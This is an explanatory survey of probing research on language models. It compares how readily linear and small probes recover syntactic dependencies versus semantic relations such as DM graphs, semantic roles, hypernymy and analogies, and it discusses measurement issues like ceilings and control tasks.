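# Why syntax is easier to probe than abstract relations in language models, and whether models need semantic structure supplied

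## Hidden states, probes and the two kinds of sentence structure

Language models learn from raw text, without labels for which word is the subject of a verb or who did what to whom. Yet the vectors that a trained model computes for each word carry a good deal of grammar. Researchers test for this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a linguistic property from those vectors. Since about 2019, probes have repeatedly recovered syntax, the grammatical links among the words of a sentence, more readily than relations of meaning.

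Researchers disagree about why syntax is easier to probe than abstract relations. Some think models can't learn enough about these relations from text alone. Others suspect that the measurements are flawed, or that models store relations in a form that simple probes miss. The dispute matters in practice because, if models do lack semantic structure, engineers could supply it, for instance as a graph that a separate program produces for each sentence.

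### From text to hidden states

A language model is a neural network that predicts words. GPT-style models predict the next word from the words before it. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the probing literature, predicts words that have been hidden in a text. Pretraining is this kind of training on a very large body of unannotated text. Finetuning then adjusts the model's weights for one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, by training it further on a smaller labelled dataset.

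The model first represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector that depends on the token's identity and perhaps its position. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's output, mixing in information from other tokens, so "bank" next to "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" next to "loan". A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and the larger version has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. When a word spans several tokens, researchers usually average the tokens' hidden states. In models that read from left to right, such as Llama-2, a word's hidden state cannot depend on the words that follow it.

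None of this contains an explicit parse tree or list of agents and patients. Any such structure would be implicit in the numbers, and finding it would take a second model.

### How a probe works

The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) uses f_l(x) to denote the representation of an input x at layer l. A probe is a function g that predicts a property z, such as part of speech, from f_l(x). Researchers train g on examples that annotators have labeled with z, then test it on sentences held out from training.

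In *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, the study at the centre of the debate about meaning relations, Wu, Peng and Smith (2020) used a fuller version of this procedure. They used two sets of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, one annotated for syntax and one for semantics, with roughly 40,000 and 34,000 training sentences respectively. The pretrained model was mainly RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On each set they trained a ceiling model and a probe. The ceiling model was a full parser on top of RoBERTa, and training also updated RoBERTa's own weights. For the probe, they froze RoBERTa's weights and removed the parser's nonlinear layers, which made the probe linear. They then compared the probe with the ceiling model on held-out sentences.

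The pretrained model is frozen because training could otherwise write the structure into the hidden states during the test. The probe's capacity is limited because a large enough network could learn to parse from almost any informative input, and its score would then reflect its own training. The ceiling is needed because raw scores on syntactic and semantic tasks can't be compared directly. A probe comes close to its ceiling when the pretrained model has made the structure readily accessible in its hidden states, and falls far short when it has not. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, the shortfall was about 14% for syntax and 25% for semantics.

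A probing score therefore depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. John Hewitt, who devised the best-known probe for syntax, explains in his essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe tests whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a way that the probe can extract. This is a narrower question than whether the model has learned the phenomenon. A probe can decode structure that plays no part in the model's predictions, and it can miss structure that is present in a form it cannot express.

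### One sentence in two formats

What counts as syntax or semantics in these experiments is settled by annotation formats. Ivanova, Oepen and colleagues (2012), in *Who Did What to Whom?*, set seven of them side by side on a newspaper sentence that Wu and colleagues later reused:

"A similar technique is almost impossible to apply to other crops"

The original goes on to name three of those crops: cotton, soybeans and rice.

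A syntactic dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it grammatically depends on. By the usual definition, every token is a node, every node has at most one head, and the graph is connected and has no cycles. DM, the semantic format in Wu and colleagues' study, relaxes most of these requirements. Its graphs derive from logical forms that a hand-built grammar of English assigns to sentences, and its links run from predicates to their arguments. The graphs omit words without content of their own, which in the example are "is", the "to" before "apply", and the "to" before "other crops".

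Three pairs of content words show the effect. The table compares DM with two syntactic trees, one in the format of the 2008 CoNLL parsing competition and one in the basic Stanford format.

| Pair | DM graph | CoNLL tree | Stanford basic tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| technique, apply | direct | through "is", "impossible" and "to" | through "impossible" |
| impossible, apply | direct | through "to" | direct |
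| apply, crops | direct | through "to" | through "to" |

Wu and colleagues describe all three pairs as connected only through other words in the syntactic graph. That fits the CoNLL tree, but the basic Stanford tree usually has content words as heads. Its root is "impossible", and "apply" is attached directly to it, so its contrast with DM is a little smaller than their description suggests.

"Technique" is the grammatical subject of "is impossible", but it is also the object of "apply", because the sentence means that someone can hardly apply the technique. In a tree, each word can have only one head. The CoNLL format uses "is" and the Stanford format uses "impossible", so neither records the link to "apply". DM records that link. It also makes "similar" a head of "technique", because the technique is what is similar, and does the same with the article "a", which it treats as a quantifier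 over techniques.

*SemEval 2014 Task 8* (Oepen, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2014) defines a semantic dependency graph as a set of labelled nodes, one per token, and a set of labelled directed edges. Any number of edges can point to a node, so a token can have several heads or none. Multiple heads are common in the DM data that Wu and colleagues reused. In DM's English newspaper text, Oepen, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2015), in *SemEval 2015 Task 18*, counted 59 edge labels. About 23% of tokens had no links. Of the remaining nodes, 27% had two or more heads, and only 2.3% of the graphs were trees.

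That departure from trees is due partly to meaning and partly to annotation conventions. DM treats adjectives and articles as predicates that take the noun as their argument, so the noun in "a similar technique" has two heads even before any verb is considered. Another semantic format, from Prague, leaves plain articles unattached and makes adjectives dependents of their nouns, and 42% of its graphs for the same sentences are trees. Ivanova and colleagues remark that syntactic and semantic representations are "anything but clearly separated universes", and the formats do overlap. Still, the syntactic and semantic analyses of the worked example differ greatly. Over the whole sentence, including the list of crops, the basic Stanford tree has 19 links, DM has 11, and they share three.

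### The structural probe

The standard example of a successful syntactic probe comes from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the geometry of the hidden states contains a whole tree, rather than only individual links. They used the fact that a tree can be reconstructed from the distances between its words, where distance is the number of links on the path between two words. Words at distance 1 are directly linked, so the distances give every link in the tree, though not its direction.

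Hidden states also have distances between them, but these mix syntax with everything else that the vectors carry. So the probe learns a matrix B that maps each hidden state into a new space, and the hypothesis is that in this space

d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where d(i, j) is the distance between words i and j in the tree, hᵢ and hⱼ are their hidden states, and the right-hand side is the ordinary squared length of the transformed difference. B is all there is to train. For a sentence of n words the loss is the sum over all pairs of the absolute difference between the two sides, divided by n², and training adjusts B to make the total over the corpus as small as possible.

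Take "Mary often sings". Both "Mary" and "often" depend on "sings", so each is at distance 1 from the verb and they are at distance 2 from each other. Suppose the hidden states have three numbers: (1, 0, 1) for "Mary", (0, 1, 2) for "often" and (0, 0, 3) for "sings". The last number is just the word's position. Without any transformation the squared distances come out as follows:

- Mary–often: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
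- often–sings: 0 + 1 + 1 = 2
- Mary–sings: 1 + 0 + 4 = 5

The minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the words, is Mary–often–sings, which follows the word order and is the wrong tree. If B keeps the first two numbers and discards the third, "Mary" becomes (1, 0), "often" becomes (0, 1) and "sings" becomes (0, 0). The squared distances are then 2 for Mary–often, 1 for often–sings and 1 for Mary–sings. These match the distances in the correct tree, and the minimum spanning tree now attaches "Mary" and "often" to the verb. The loss for this sentence falls from 12/9 to zero.

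Squaring the distances makes it possible to represent a head with more than two dependents exactly. With plain distances, two dependents at distance 1 from their head and 2 from each other must sit on exactly opposite sides of it, which leaves no position for a third. Squared distances let each dependent branch off at a right angle to the others, and a space of many dimensions has room for many such branches. Hewitt and Manning report only that squaring worked better in practice. To recover the direction of links, they trained a second matrix, under which the squared length of a word's vector approximates the word's depth in the tree. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

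They scored the reconstructed trees by the share of links placed correctly, ignoring direction and labels (UUAS). The best layer of BERT's larger version reached 82.5%, and ELMo, an older recurrent network, reached 77.0%. Linking every word to its neighbour scored 48.9%, and a network with ELMo's dimensions but random weights scored 59.8%, so the probe was not simply learning to parse from any vectors it was given. The vectors had 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but letting B map them into more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

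Later work has added detail to this result without overturning it. The structural probe is a strict test that understates how much syntax a small probe can extract. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared it with a conventional parser that had equally few parameters, and the parser scored higher on UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B as well as BERT. The probes did much better than raw hidden states overall, but no better on very deeply nested links in natural text. They were also biased towards linking words that stand close together. In simple test sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*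 (2026) reports peak UUAS between 0.56 and 0.67 for 13 such probes, but on web text, so the figures are not directly comparable with BERT's on newspaper prose. The peaks fell in the middle of the network, which is where syntax is usually easiest to recover according to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 56 probing studies.

A DM graph does not fit the structural probe without changes, because unattached words have no distance to other words and path length does not distinguish an agent from a patient. The polar probe extends the structural probe by adding direction and labels for syntactic trees. Wu and colleagues instead used the same simplified parser design for both formats. The design scores each pair of words for a link and each link for a label. Their result is therefore about classification, while Hewitt and Manning's is about the shape of the space.

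### Four senses of "abstract"

"Abstract" has at least four meanings in this literature, so it is ambiguous to say that probes do worse the more abstract the structure. A structure may be abstract because it is further from the word string, so that different wordings share it. It may require knowledge of what words mean. It may relate two things rather than describe one. Or it may hold across domains, as "cause of" applies to both floods and bankruptcies.

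Six structures that recur in the debate score quite differently on the four. Semantic roles identify which participant does what. Mary is the agent in both "Mary pushed John" and "John was pushed by Mary", although the grammatical subject changes. AMR represents a sentence as a graph of concepts that need not match its words one for one, so "Mary's pushing of John" gets the same core graph as those two sentences. Hypernymy is the kind-of relation, as between "spaniel" and "dog". An analogy matches one relation with another, as in "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan".

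| Structure | Distance from the word string | Knowledge of word meaning | What it relates | Across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | small | little | nothing; it labels one word | yes |
| Syntactic dependency | small | some, for ambiguous attachments | two words in a sentence | yes |
| Semantic role | moderate | what each verb's participants do | predicate and argument | broad roles such as agent, yes; finer ones vary by verb |
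| AMR | large | word senses | many concepts at once | the format, yes |
| Hypernymy | not in the sentence at all | essential | two word meanings | yes |
| Analogy | not in the sentence at all | usually essential | two pairs | often, though both pairs may share a domain |

In practice, the properties in the columns do not always occur together. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts eight labelling tasks into a common format. Dependency labelling relates two words, just as semantic role labelling does, so relating pairs is not peculiar to semantics. Entity typing concerns meaning but labels only a single stretch of text. Entity types can also be predicted largely from the words themselves. A classifier given only BERT's context-free word vectors scored 91 out of 100 on entity types and 75 on the core semantic roles, because much of the type of "Disney" can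 be inferred from the word alone, while no noun shows by itself whether it is the agent.

Syntax is arguably the most abstract structure in the table in terms of generality across domains. The relation "subject of" applies to any verb on any topic, and speakers can parse Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" without making sense of it. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that word predictability had little effect on their probes' accuracy, although they also cite earlier work in which structural probes failed to generalize to sentences of invented words.

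Analogies also count against the simple summary, because they show that a relation can be remote from the sentence and still have a simple linear form. Well before BERT, researchers had found that some analogies correspond to vector offsets in word embeddings, so that the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Hewitt and Manning present their own finding as a structural property of the same sort. The comparison between Stanford dependencies and DM tests only some of these senses. Both formats link pairs of words in text from the same newspaper, and they differ mainly in how closely the links follow the wording and in how much one must know about the words to draw them.

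## The view that pretraining surfaces syntax but not relations of meaning

One explanation of the gap is that probing results reflect what models learn, because predicting words forces a model to work out grammar but doesn't force it to work out relations of meaning to the same degree. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) suggest a version of this view in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*. Syntax trees, they propose, may be an intermediate result that a model needs in order to predict words, whereas semantic information emerges as an indirect consequence of predicting them well. Pretraining would then leave syntax in a form that a small probe can recover, and training with labels would have to supply much of the semantic structure.

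Probing can test this view by measuring how much a model's hidden states improve on a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, or how far they fall short of a ceiling model.

### Gains over word vectors without context

Tenney and colleagues measured probe performance against a baseline. Their method, edge probing, turns each task into labeling one or two spans of text. For semantic roles, the probe might receive the hidden states of "eat" and of "strawberry ice cream", and it has to predict that the second is the thing eaten. It does not have to find the spans itself. The probe compresses each span into one vector by a weighted average, and a two-layer network predicts the labels, so the probe is small but not linear. It never receives the hidden states of the other words, so the pretrained model must have already encoded any information the probe uses about the rest of the sentence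 in the hidden states of these spans.

The baseline is the same probe trained on the model's word vectors before they include any context. The table gives the baseline score for ELMo, then the gain from using full hidden states instead, for both ELMo and the larger version of BERT. Scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 balances the share of predicted labels that are correct against the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

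| Task | ELMo baseline | ELMo gain | BERT-large gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase types | 69.1 | 15.4 | 18.0 |
| Syntactic dependencies | 80.4 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Core semantic roles (agent, patient) | 73.6 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Other semantic roles (cause, purpose) | 75.4 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | 75.3 | 8.7 | 15.7 |
| Coreference, Winograd sentences | 54.3 | −0.8 | 8.4 |
| Proto-roles, newspaper text | 80.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
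| Proto-roles, web text | 82.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Relation classification | 55.7 | 22.1 | 26.2 |

Proto-roles are finer properties of participants, such as whether the one who pushes is aware of doing so. Winograd sentences contain pronouns that grammar alone leaves ambiguous. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", a reader has to work out that "they" refers to the characters.

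ELMo's hidden states add about 14 or 15 points over the word vectors on the two syntactic tasks, 1 to 5 on proto-roles and nothing on Winograd sentences. A high baseline does not explain the difference, because the word vectors score about 80 on both dependencies and newspaper proto-roles. Of the 20 or so points left to gain, context adds roughly 70% for dependencies and less than a quarter for proto-roles.

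Core roles and relation classification are exceptions, with larger gains than syntax. Tenney and colleagues explain the gain for core roles by their close link to grammatical position, since the subject of an active verb is usually the agent. The gain is half as large for roles such as cause and purpose, which depend more on meaning. For relation classification, their explanation is that single words often indicate the relation. For example, a sentence containing "caused" probably describes a cause and its effect. Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the baseline achieved more than 70% of ELMo's gain.

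Nearby words also reveal much of the syntactic structure that probes recover easily. A version of the baseline with access to two words on either side reached 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies, parts of speech and core semantic roles, but it fell further behind on coreference, proto-roles and the other semantic roles.

The results for BERT-large fit this view less clearly. It gains as much on ordinary coreference as on dependencies. It also beats the Winograd baseline by 8 points, although the runs varied so widely that the 95% interval is about ±6 points. Tenney and colleagues took this as a hint that deeper models might keep improving on hard semantic tasks. But context still added little on proto-roles.

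### Shortfall from a full parser

Wu and colleagues measured how far their probe scored below a ceiling, and had it parse whole sentences instead of labelling spans it was given. The parser scores the possible links between words. For syntax, an algorithm then picks the highest-scoring tree, while for DM the parser decides on each link separately. The syntactic score is the share of words with the right head and the right label, and the DM score is F1 over labelled links.

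| Model | Syntax: ceiling | Syntax: probe | Syntax: shortfall | DM: ceiling | DM: probe | DM: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 95.2 | 81.7 | 14.2% | 94.2 | 70.7 | 24.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.3 | 77.7 | 18.5% | 94.4 | 67.7 | 28.3% |
| BERT-base | 94.6 | 81.0 | 14.4% | 93.6 | 70.4 | 24.8% |

The raw scores are not directly comparable because the label sets differ, one score counts words while the other counts links, and some of the difficulty comes from the annotation. The same problems affect the ceiling model's score on each task, so measuring the shortfall from that score corrects for them.

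In this case the correction changes little, because the two ceilings are only a point apart. Once finetuned, RoBERTa parses DM almost as accurately as syntax, so DM is not much harder for a finetuned model. The two differ more in how much a linear probe can recover without finetuning.

The gap is wider when whole sentences are scored. On syntax, RoBERTa-base's ceiling model gets every link and label right in 50.3% of sentences, and the probe does so in 13.9%. On DM, the figures are 48.5% for the ceiling model and 3.1% for the probe.

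RoBERTa-large has nearly three times as many parameters as the base version and was trained on the same text. Its ceilings were almost the same, but its probes did worse on both tasks. Wu and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that larger pretrained models do not necessarily offer better structural information. The result is evidence against the hope that scale alone will surface relations of meaning. The problem is not specific to meaning, though, since the shortfall grew by about four percentage points for syntax and three for DM.

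BERT-base shows the same pattern, though only in a single run, and preliminary experiments with other semantic formats gave similar results. The researchers did not tune any settings for the probing runs, and the two tasks differ in more than how semantic they are, so part of the gap may come from the measurement. The study also has no baseline from an untrained network, so it cannot show how much of the 70.7 comes from RoBERTa's pretraining and how much a linear parser would achieve without it.

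### Semantic roles asked as questions

A more recent experiment includes lower and upper bounds for comparison. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four GPT-style models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The models range from 0.4 million to 57 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

They replaced role labels with questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent, and the answer to "Where did someone take a walk?" is the location. The model's input is the question followed by the sentence, and the probe has to mark where the answer starts and ends. The probe consists of two learned vectors, one that scores each token as a possible start and another that scores it as a possible end. The F1 score here measures the overlap between the marked answer and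 the correct one.

Griffiths and Musolesi ran each model in three conditions. Full finetuning updates all the weights. In the frozen condition, the layers keep their pretrained weights while the probe learns. The random condition is the same as the frozen one, except that the layers have random weights. A normalized score then gives the share of the attainable improvement that pretraining delivers by itself:

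E = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random)

For the largest model this is (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 18.6 / 39.7, or about 0.47.

| Parameters | Random | Frozen | Full finetuning | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

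Larger models learn more about roles from raw text, even though the score falls, and labelled training still adds more. The frozen probe improves at every step, by 8 points in all. The score falls because finetuning improves by 21 points, so pretraining accounts for a smaller share of the total.

The models were also only partly frozen. The input has a separator token between question and sentence, and the token was not used this way in pretraining. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore let training adjust the token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model. In the largest model, this adds about 23 million trainable numbers to a probe that otherwise has two vectors. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so embeddings alone cannot distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog". But training can change the embeddings so that the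 frozen layers produce more useful hidden states, and pretrained layers may well respond to such changes better than random ones.

A stricter test froze every embedding except the separator's. At the largest size, the pretrained model scored 31.6 and the random one 28.0, which cut the pretrained model's lead from 18.6 points to 3.6. The lead was 2.7 points at the next size down and not significant at the two smallest sizes. Using the stricter scores in the same formula, with the ceiling still at 65.8, gives an E of about 0.10 for the largest model. That is probably too low, because training only one token's embedding limits how well a model can adapt to the task. For a model of this size, then, pretraining seems to make between a tenth and a half of the attainable role information available to a linear probe.

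The models are tiny and were trained on little text. The largest had fewer than two tokens of distinct text per parameter, against a recommended ratio of about 20, and its probing scores were still rising when pretraining stopped, so its results are conservative. But GPT-2, which was trained on far more text, did only slightly better. The best single layer scored 31.2 in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and 35.1 in the 355-million-parameter version, compared with 30.8 in the largest of the tiny models.

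Griffiths and Musolesi present their results mainly as evidence that role understanding does emerge from pretraining. It emerges incompletely, as the face-value reading predicts. But they did not test a syntactic task in the same way, so the experiment cannot show that models would have done better on syntax.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of syntax and of agent and patient roles on sentence representations in four large language models. The researchers measured how similar the models' representations of two sentences were. Similarity followed syntax and, unlike human judgments of similarity, did not depend on whether the sentences assigned agent and patient in the same way. They also found little evidence of role information in any subset of hidden units. However, some attention heads, the components that move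 information between tokens, tracked roles robustly and independently of syntax. Denning and colleagues conclude that the models can extract roles, but that roles shape their representations less than they shape human judgments. This supports the claim that hidden states favour syntax, but weakens the claim that the models never learned who did what to whom.

### Relations between word meanings

Agents and patients at least appear in the sentence, but a text about a spaniel seldom mentions that a spaniel is a dog. A model has to gather such relations from many texts, so they ought to be hard to learn from word prediction.

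*Bridging Perception, Memory, and Inference through Semantic Relations* (Björklund, Dahlgren Lindström and Drewes, 2021) used linear probes to test for relations of meaning between word pairs from WordNet, a hand-built database of concepts and their relations. The probe took the vectors of two nouns and predicted whether, for example, the second was a hypernym (a broader term) of the first. Guessing scores just over 50% on this task. With RoBERTa's vectors, the probe reached 64.1% on hypernyms and 62.7% on meronyms (parts, as a branch is part of a tree). With vectors from word2vec, a 2013 method that ignores context, it reached 69.1% and 68.8%. A transformer beat word2vec only on hyponyms, the reverse of hypernyms, where RoBERTa scored 58.2%.

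The low scores are weak evidence of missing knowledge, because the probe applies a linear map to the two concatenated vectors, which amounts to scoring each word separately and adding the results. It can learn that "animal" looks like a general term, but not whether "animal" and "poodle" belong together. Word2vec's lead is harder to dismiss, since all the models were tested with the same probe.

Aspillaga and colleagues let their probe combine the two words nonlinearly and took the contextual models' vectors from sentences in which the words occur. With these changes, contextual models moved slightly ahead. F1 for recognizing hypernym pairs ranged from 0.77 for word2vec to 0.84 for the smaller RoBERTa. The researchers then used the probe's predictions to rebuild a piece of WordNet with 46 concepts. The best reconstruction, from BERT, was about 49 edits from the correct tree, compared with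 59 for word2vec's. The rebuilt trees captured the main categories but missed finer relations. Linear tests in the style of the structural probe did not recover the hierarchy. Aspillaga and colleagues infer that the models do encode it, but in a nonlinear form.

One can also set hidden states aside and ask the models. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, gave 10,507 unfinished sentences, such as "a wall is a part of a", to 48 people and to six models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3. The sentences covered six relations, namely hypernymy and hyponymy, part and whole in both directions, synonymy and antonymy. The researchers scored the answers on five metrics:

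- Soundness is how often the first answer is correct.
- Completeness is how many of the correct answers appear.
- Symmetry, for synonyms and antonyms, is whether each word of a pair elicits the other.
- Prototypicality is how closely the ranking of answers resembles the human one.
- Distinguishability is whether words in the requested relation rank above words in other relations.

People's first answers were correct 90% of the time for antonyms and between 54% and 75% for the other relations. The best model reached 57% for antonyms and typically around 30% for the others. Of the 30 ordered pairs of relations, people could distinguish about 21 on average, and the models between 7.5 and 12.3. In Llama, the newest family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised average soundness by only 0.01 or 0.02, and the smaller version was generally better on hypernymy and antonymy.

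Antonymy is the exception on every metric. Cao and colleagues suspect that opposites are easier because they often appear together in text, in phrases such as "day or night". This co-occurrence also leads to errors. For "an answer is similar to a", people offered "response", "reply" and "solution", while five of the six models ranked "question" first. If the suspicion is right, the exception supports the view, because the models do best on the one relation of meaning that is visible in the word string.

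The gap between the models and people is partly due to the format, however. People had instructions to answer with nouns, while the models only had a sentence to continue. The top three continuations of the "answer" sentence included "in" for one Llama model and "but" for the other. Cao and colleagues used several prompts for each relation, but they acknowledge that such results depend heavily on the wording.

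### Analogies, and how newer models do

Analogies add another step, because the solver has to identify a relation in one pair of words and find it again in another. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) tested language models on analogy problems from sources including the SAT, a US college admission test. In one problem, the solver has to choose the pair related most like "word" and "language". The answer is "note" and "music". The relation between "week" and "year" is less similar, even though a year also consists of weeks. The researchers put each candidate pair into a sentence of the form "word is to language as note is to music" and chose the one to which the model gave the highest probability, after some adjustments for how likely the words were anyway.

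On the SAT problems, where guessing scores 20%, BERT scored 41.8%, RoBERTa 53.4% and GPT-2 56.7%. FastText, a set of word vectors without context, scored 47.8% by comparing vector differences, so BERT did worse than a much simpler method. On the standard Google test, with well-defined relations such as "capital of", FastText scored 96.6% and GPT-2 95.2%. Accuracy was lower on problems that people also find harder, which tend to be more abstract ("witness is to testimony as generator is to electricity") or to contain rare words. GPT-3 scored 53.7% on the full SAT set without examples in its prompt, below the 56.4% of a statistical method from 2005, and 65.2% with examples.

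These scores depend heavily on how the models are tested. GPT-2 scored 35.9% with the default scoring formula and 56.7% after Ushio and colleagues tuned the formula and the prompt on 37 practice problems. That difference is larger than the difference between the best and worst tuned models.

This view is largely out of date for recent models. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, 846 unfinished analogies that people had completed in an earlier experiment. New participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the answers to a large subset of the analogies preserved the relation. On average, five of the six models scored higher than people, GPT-5-mini by 0.18 points, and Qwen3-32B matched them. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", models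 answered "shock", which raters scored higher than the best human answer, "chaos". Of 1,869 rated answers that only models had given, 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem.

The advantage is small and comes from a long tail of poor human answers. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers. Matching people's typical answers is still a large improvement on BERT's results, and the problems covered 20 types of relation, including part and whole, cause and effect, and agent and instrument. Ratings of free answers are not comparable with accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so nobody can say from these figures how many points the newer models have gained.

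Work on hidden states points the same way. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (late 2025) examines stories that share a structure but few words, and reports that the analogical structure becomes increasingly linearly separable in a model's middle layers. A simple probe can therefore detect at least some abstract relations. However, the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that on the E-KAR benchmark, success at solving an analogy and success at identifying the relation behind it overlapped less in models than in people. Some correct answers may therefore rest on something other than the relation.

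Newer evidence is mixed on how well models identify who did what to whom. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) tested GPT-4o on Hebrew, Russian and French text, with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-4o found the arguments of predicates about as well as models finetuned for the task, but it was far worse at writing the questions that express each argument's role, scoring between 10 and 14 out of 100 for an exact match with the reference question.

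Prompted models have a similar problem with syntax, so the problem may not be specific to semantics. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026) reports best labelled attachment scores of 72.4 for gpt-oss and 73.2 for Qwen, both prompted. Stanza, a parser trained on annotated trees, scored 88.0 on the same test. The prompted models trail by about 15 points even though syntax is the structure that is easiest to recover with probes. For either kind of structure, labelled training probably consists partly of teaching the annotators' conventions, and a model could understand a sentence perfectly well without knowing them.

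The claim that pretrained models handle abstract relations poorly was reasonable in 2021, but it no longer holds for analogies in general. The narrower claim that pretraining leaves such relations less accessible to simple probes than syntax is harder to reassess, because behavioural tests do not measure it and outside researchers cannot run the probes on closed models such as GPT-5-mini.

### Learning meaning from form

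A theoretical argument also supports this view. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate. A model that learns only from text has access only to the form. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But it has never encountered the things the messages are about. When the other person meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful advice to give, and listening to more messages of the same kind would not help.

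Wu and colleagues cite Bender and Koller's argument as a reason to doubt that pretrained models capture meaning, and Björklund and colleagues cite it in favour of combining neural networks with knowledge bases. Yet scores from probing predicate-argument structure cannot by themselves establish or refute the argument's conclusion, because a DM graph links words to other words. A parser could draw every link in the sentence about the technique and the crops without any connection to actual crops. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the impossibility claim concerns grounded semantics, or meaning tied to the world.

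The argument also doesn't predict that syntax would be easier to probe than semantic relations. Raw text contains neither syntax trees nor DM graphs, and linguists have to add both. Explaining the difference takes a further premise about what word prediction requires, such as the suggestion by Aspillaga and colleagues that models need syntax trees as an intermediate step.

The ceiling model is a further difficulty for the stronger conclusion. After finetuning on annotated sentences, RoBERTa parses DM almost as accurately as syntax. The annotations are just more symbols attached to text and give the model no contact with the world, so if a lack of grounding had kept DM structure out of reach, they could not have solved the problem.

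Taxonomic relations come closer to what Bender and Koller have in mind, because a hypernym such as "animal" applies to things we can see. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, but whose training with images left out hypernyms. The models could still apply hypernyms to images, using what the language model had learned from text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) suggests that images add little to the taxonomy itself. It compares models with and without image training, in part by how closely the similarities among their concepts follow WordNet.

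Bender and Koller could accept both findings, because their argument is about the link between words and pictures, which training with images still supplied. Their argument is not about how words relate to one another, so it gives little support to the idea that a model trained on text cannot learn that a spaniel is a dog.

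## The view that the gap comes from how it is measured

Syntactic and semantic tests differ in their training data and scoring rules, as well as in the structure they measure. Part of the gap may therefore have little to do with what the model learned in pretraining.

### When the probe learns the task

Even a small probe can learn to do a task on its own instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. Often it only has to recognize words, which is easy because a token's hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to. A probe that memorizes that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner will do well on parts of speech even if the model doesn't represent them.

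Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. A control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as a linguistic task, but random labels. For parts of speech, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might always be an adverb. For dependencies, they gave each word one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Pretraining cannot have taught a model these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The measure is

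selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a learned matrix and then by the other word's vector.

| Probe | Task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | parts of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | parts of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
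| Bilinear | dependency heads | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | dependency heads | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are equally accurate, but the larger one can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6 but reduced accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

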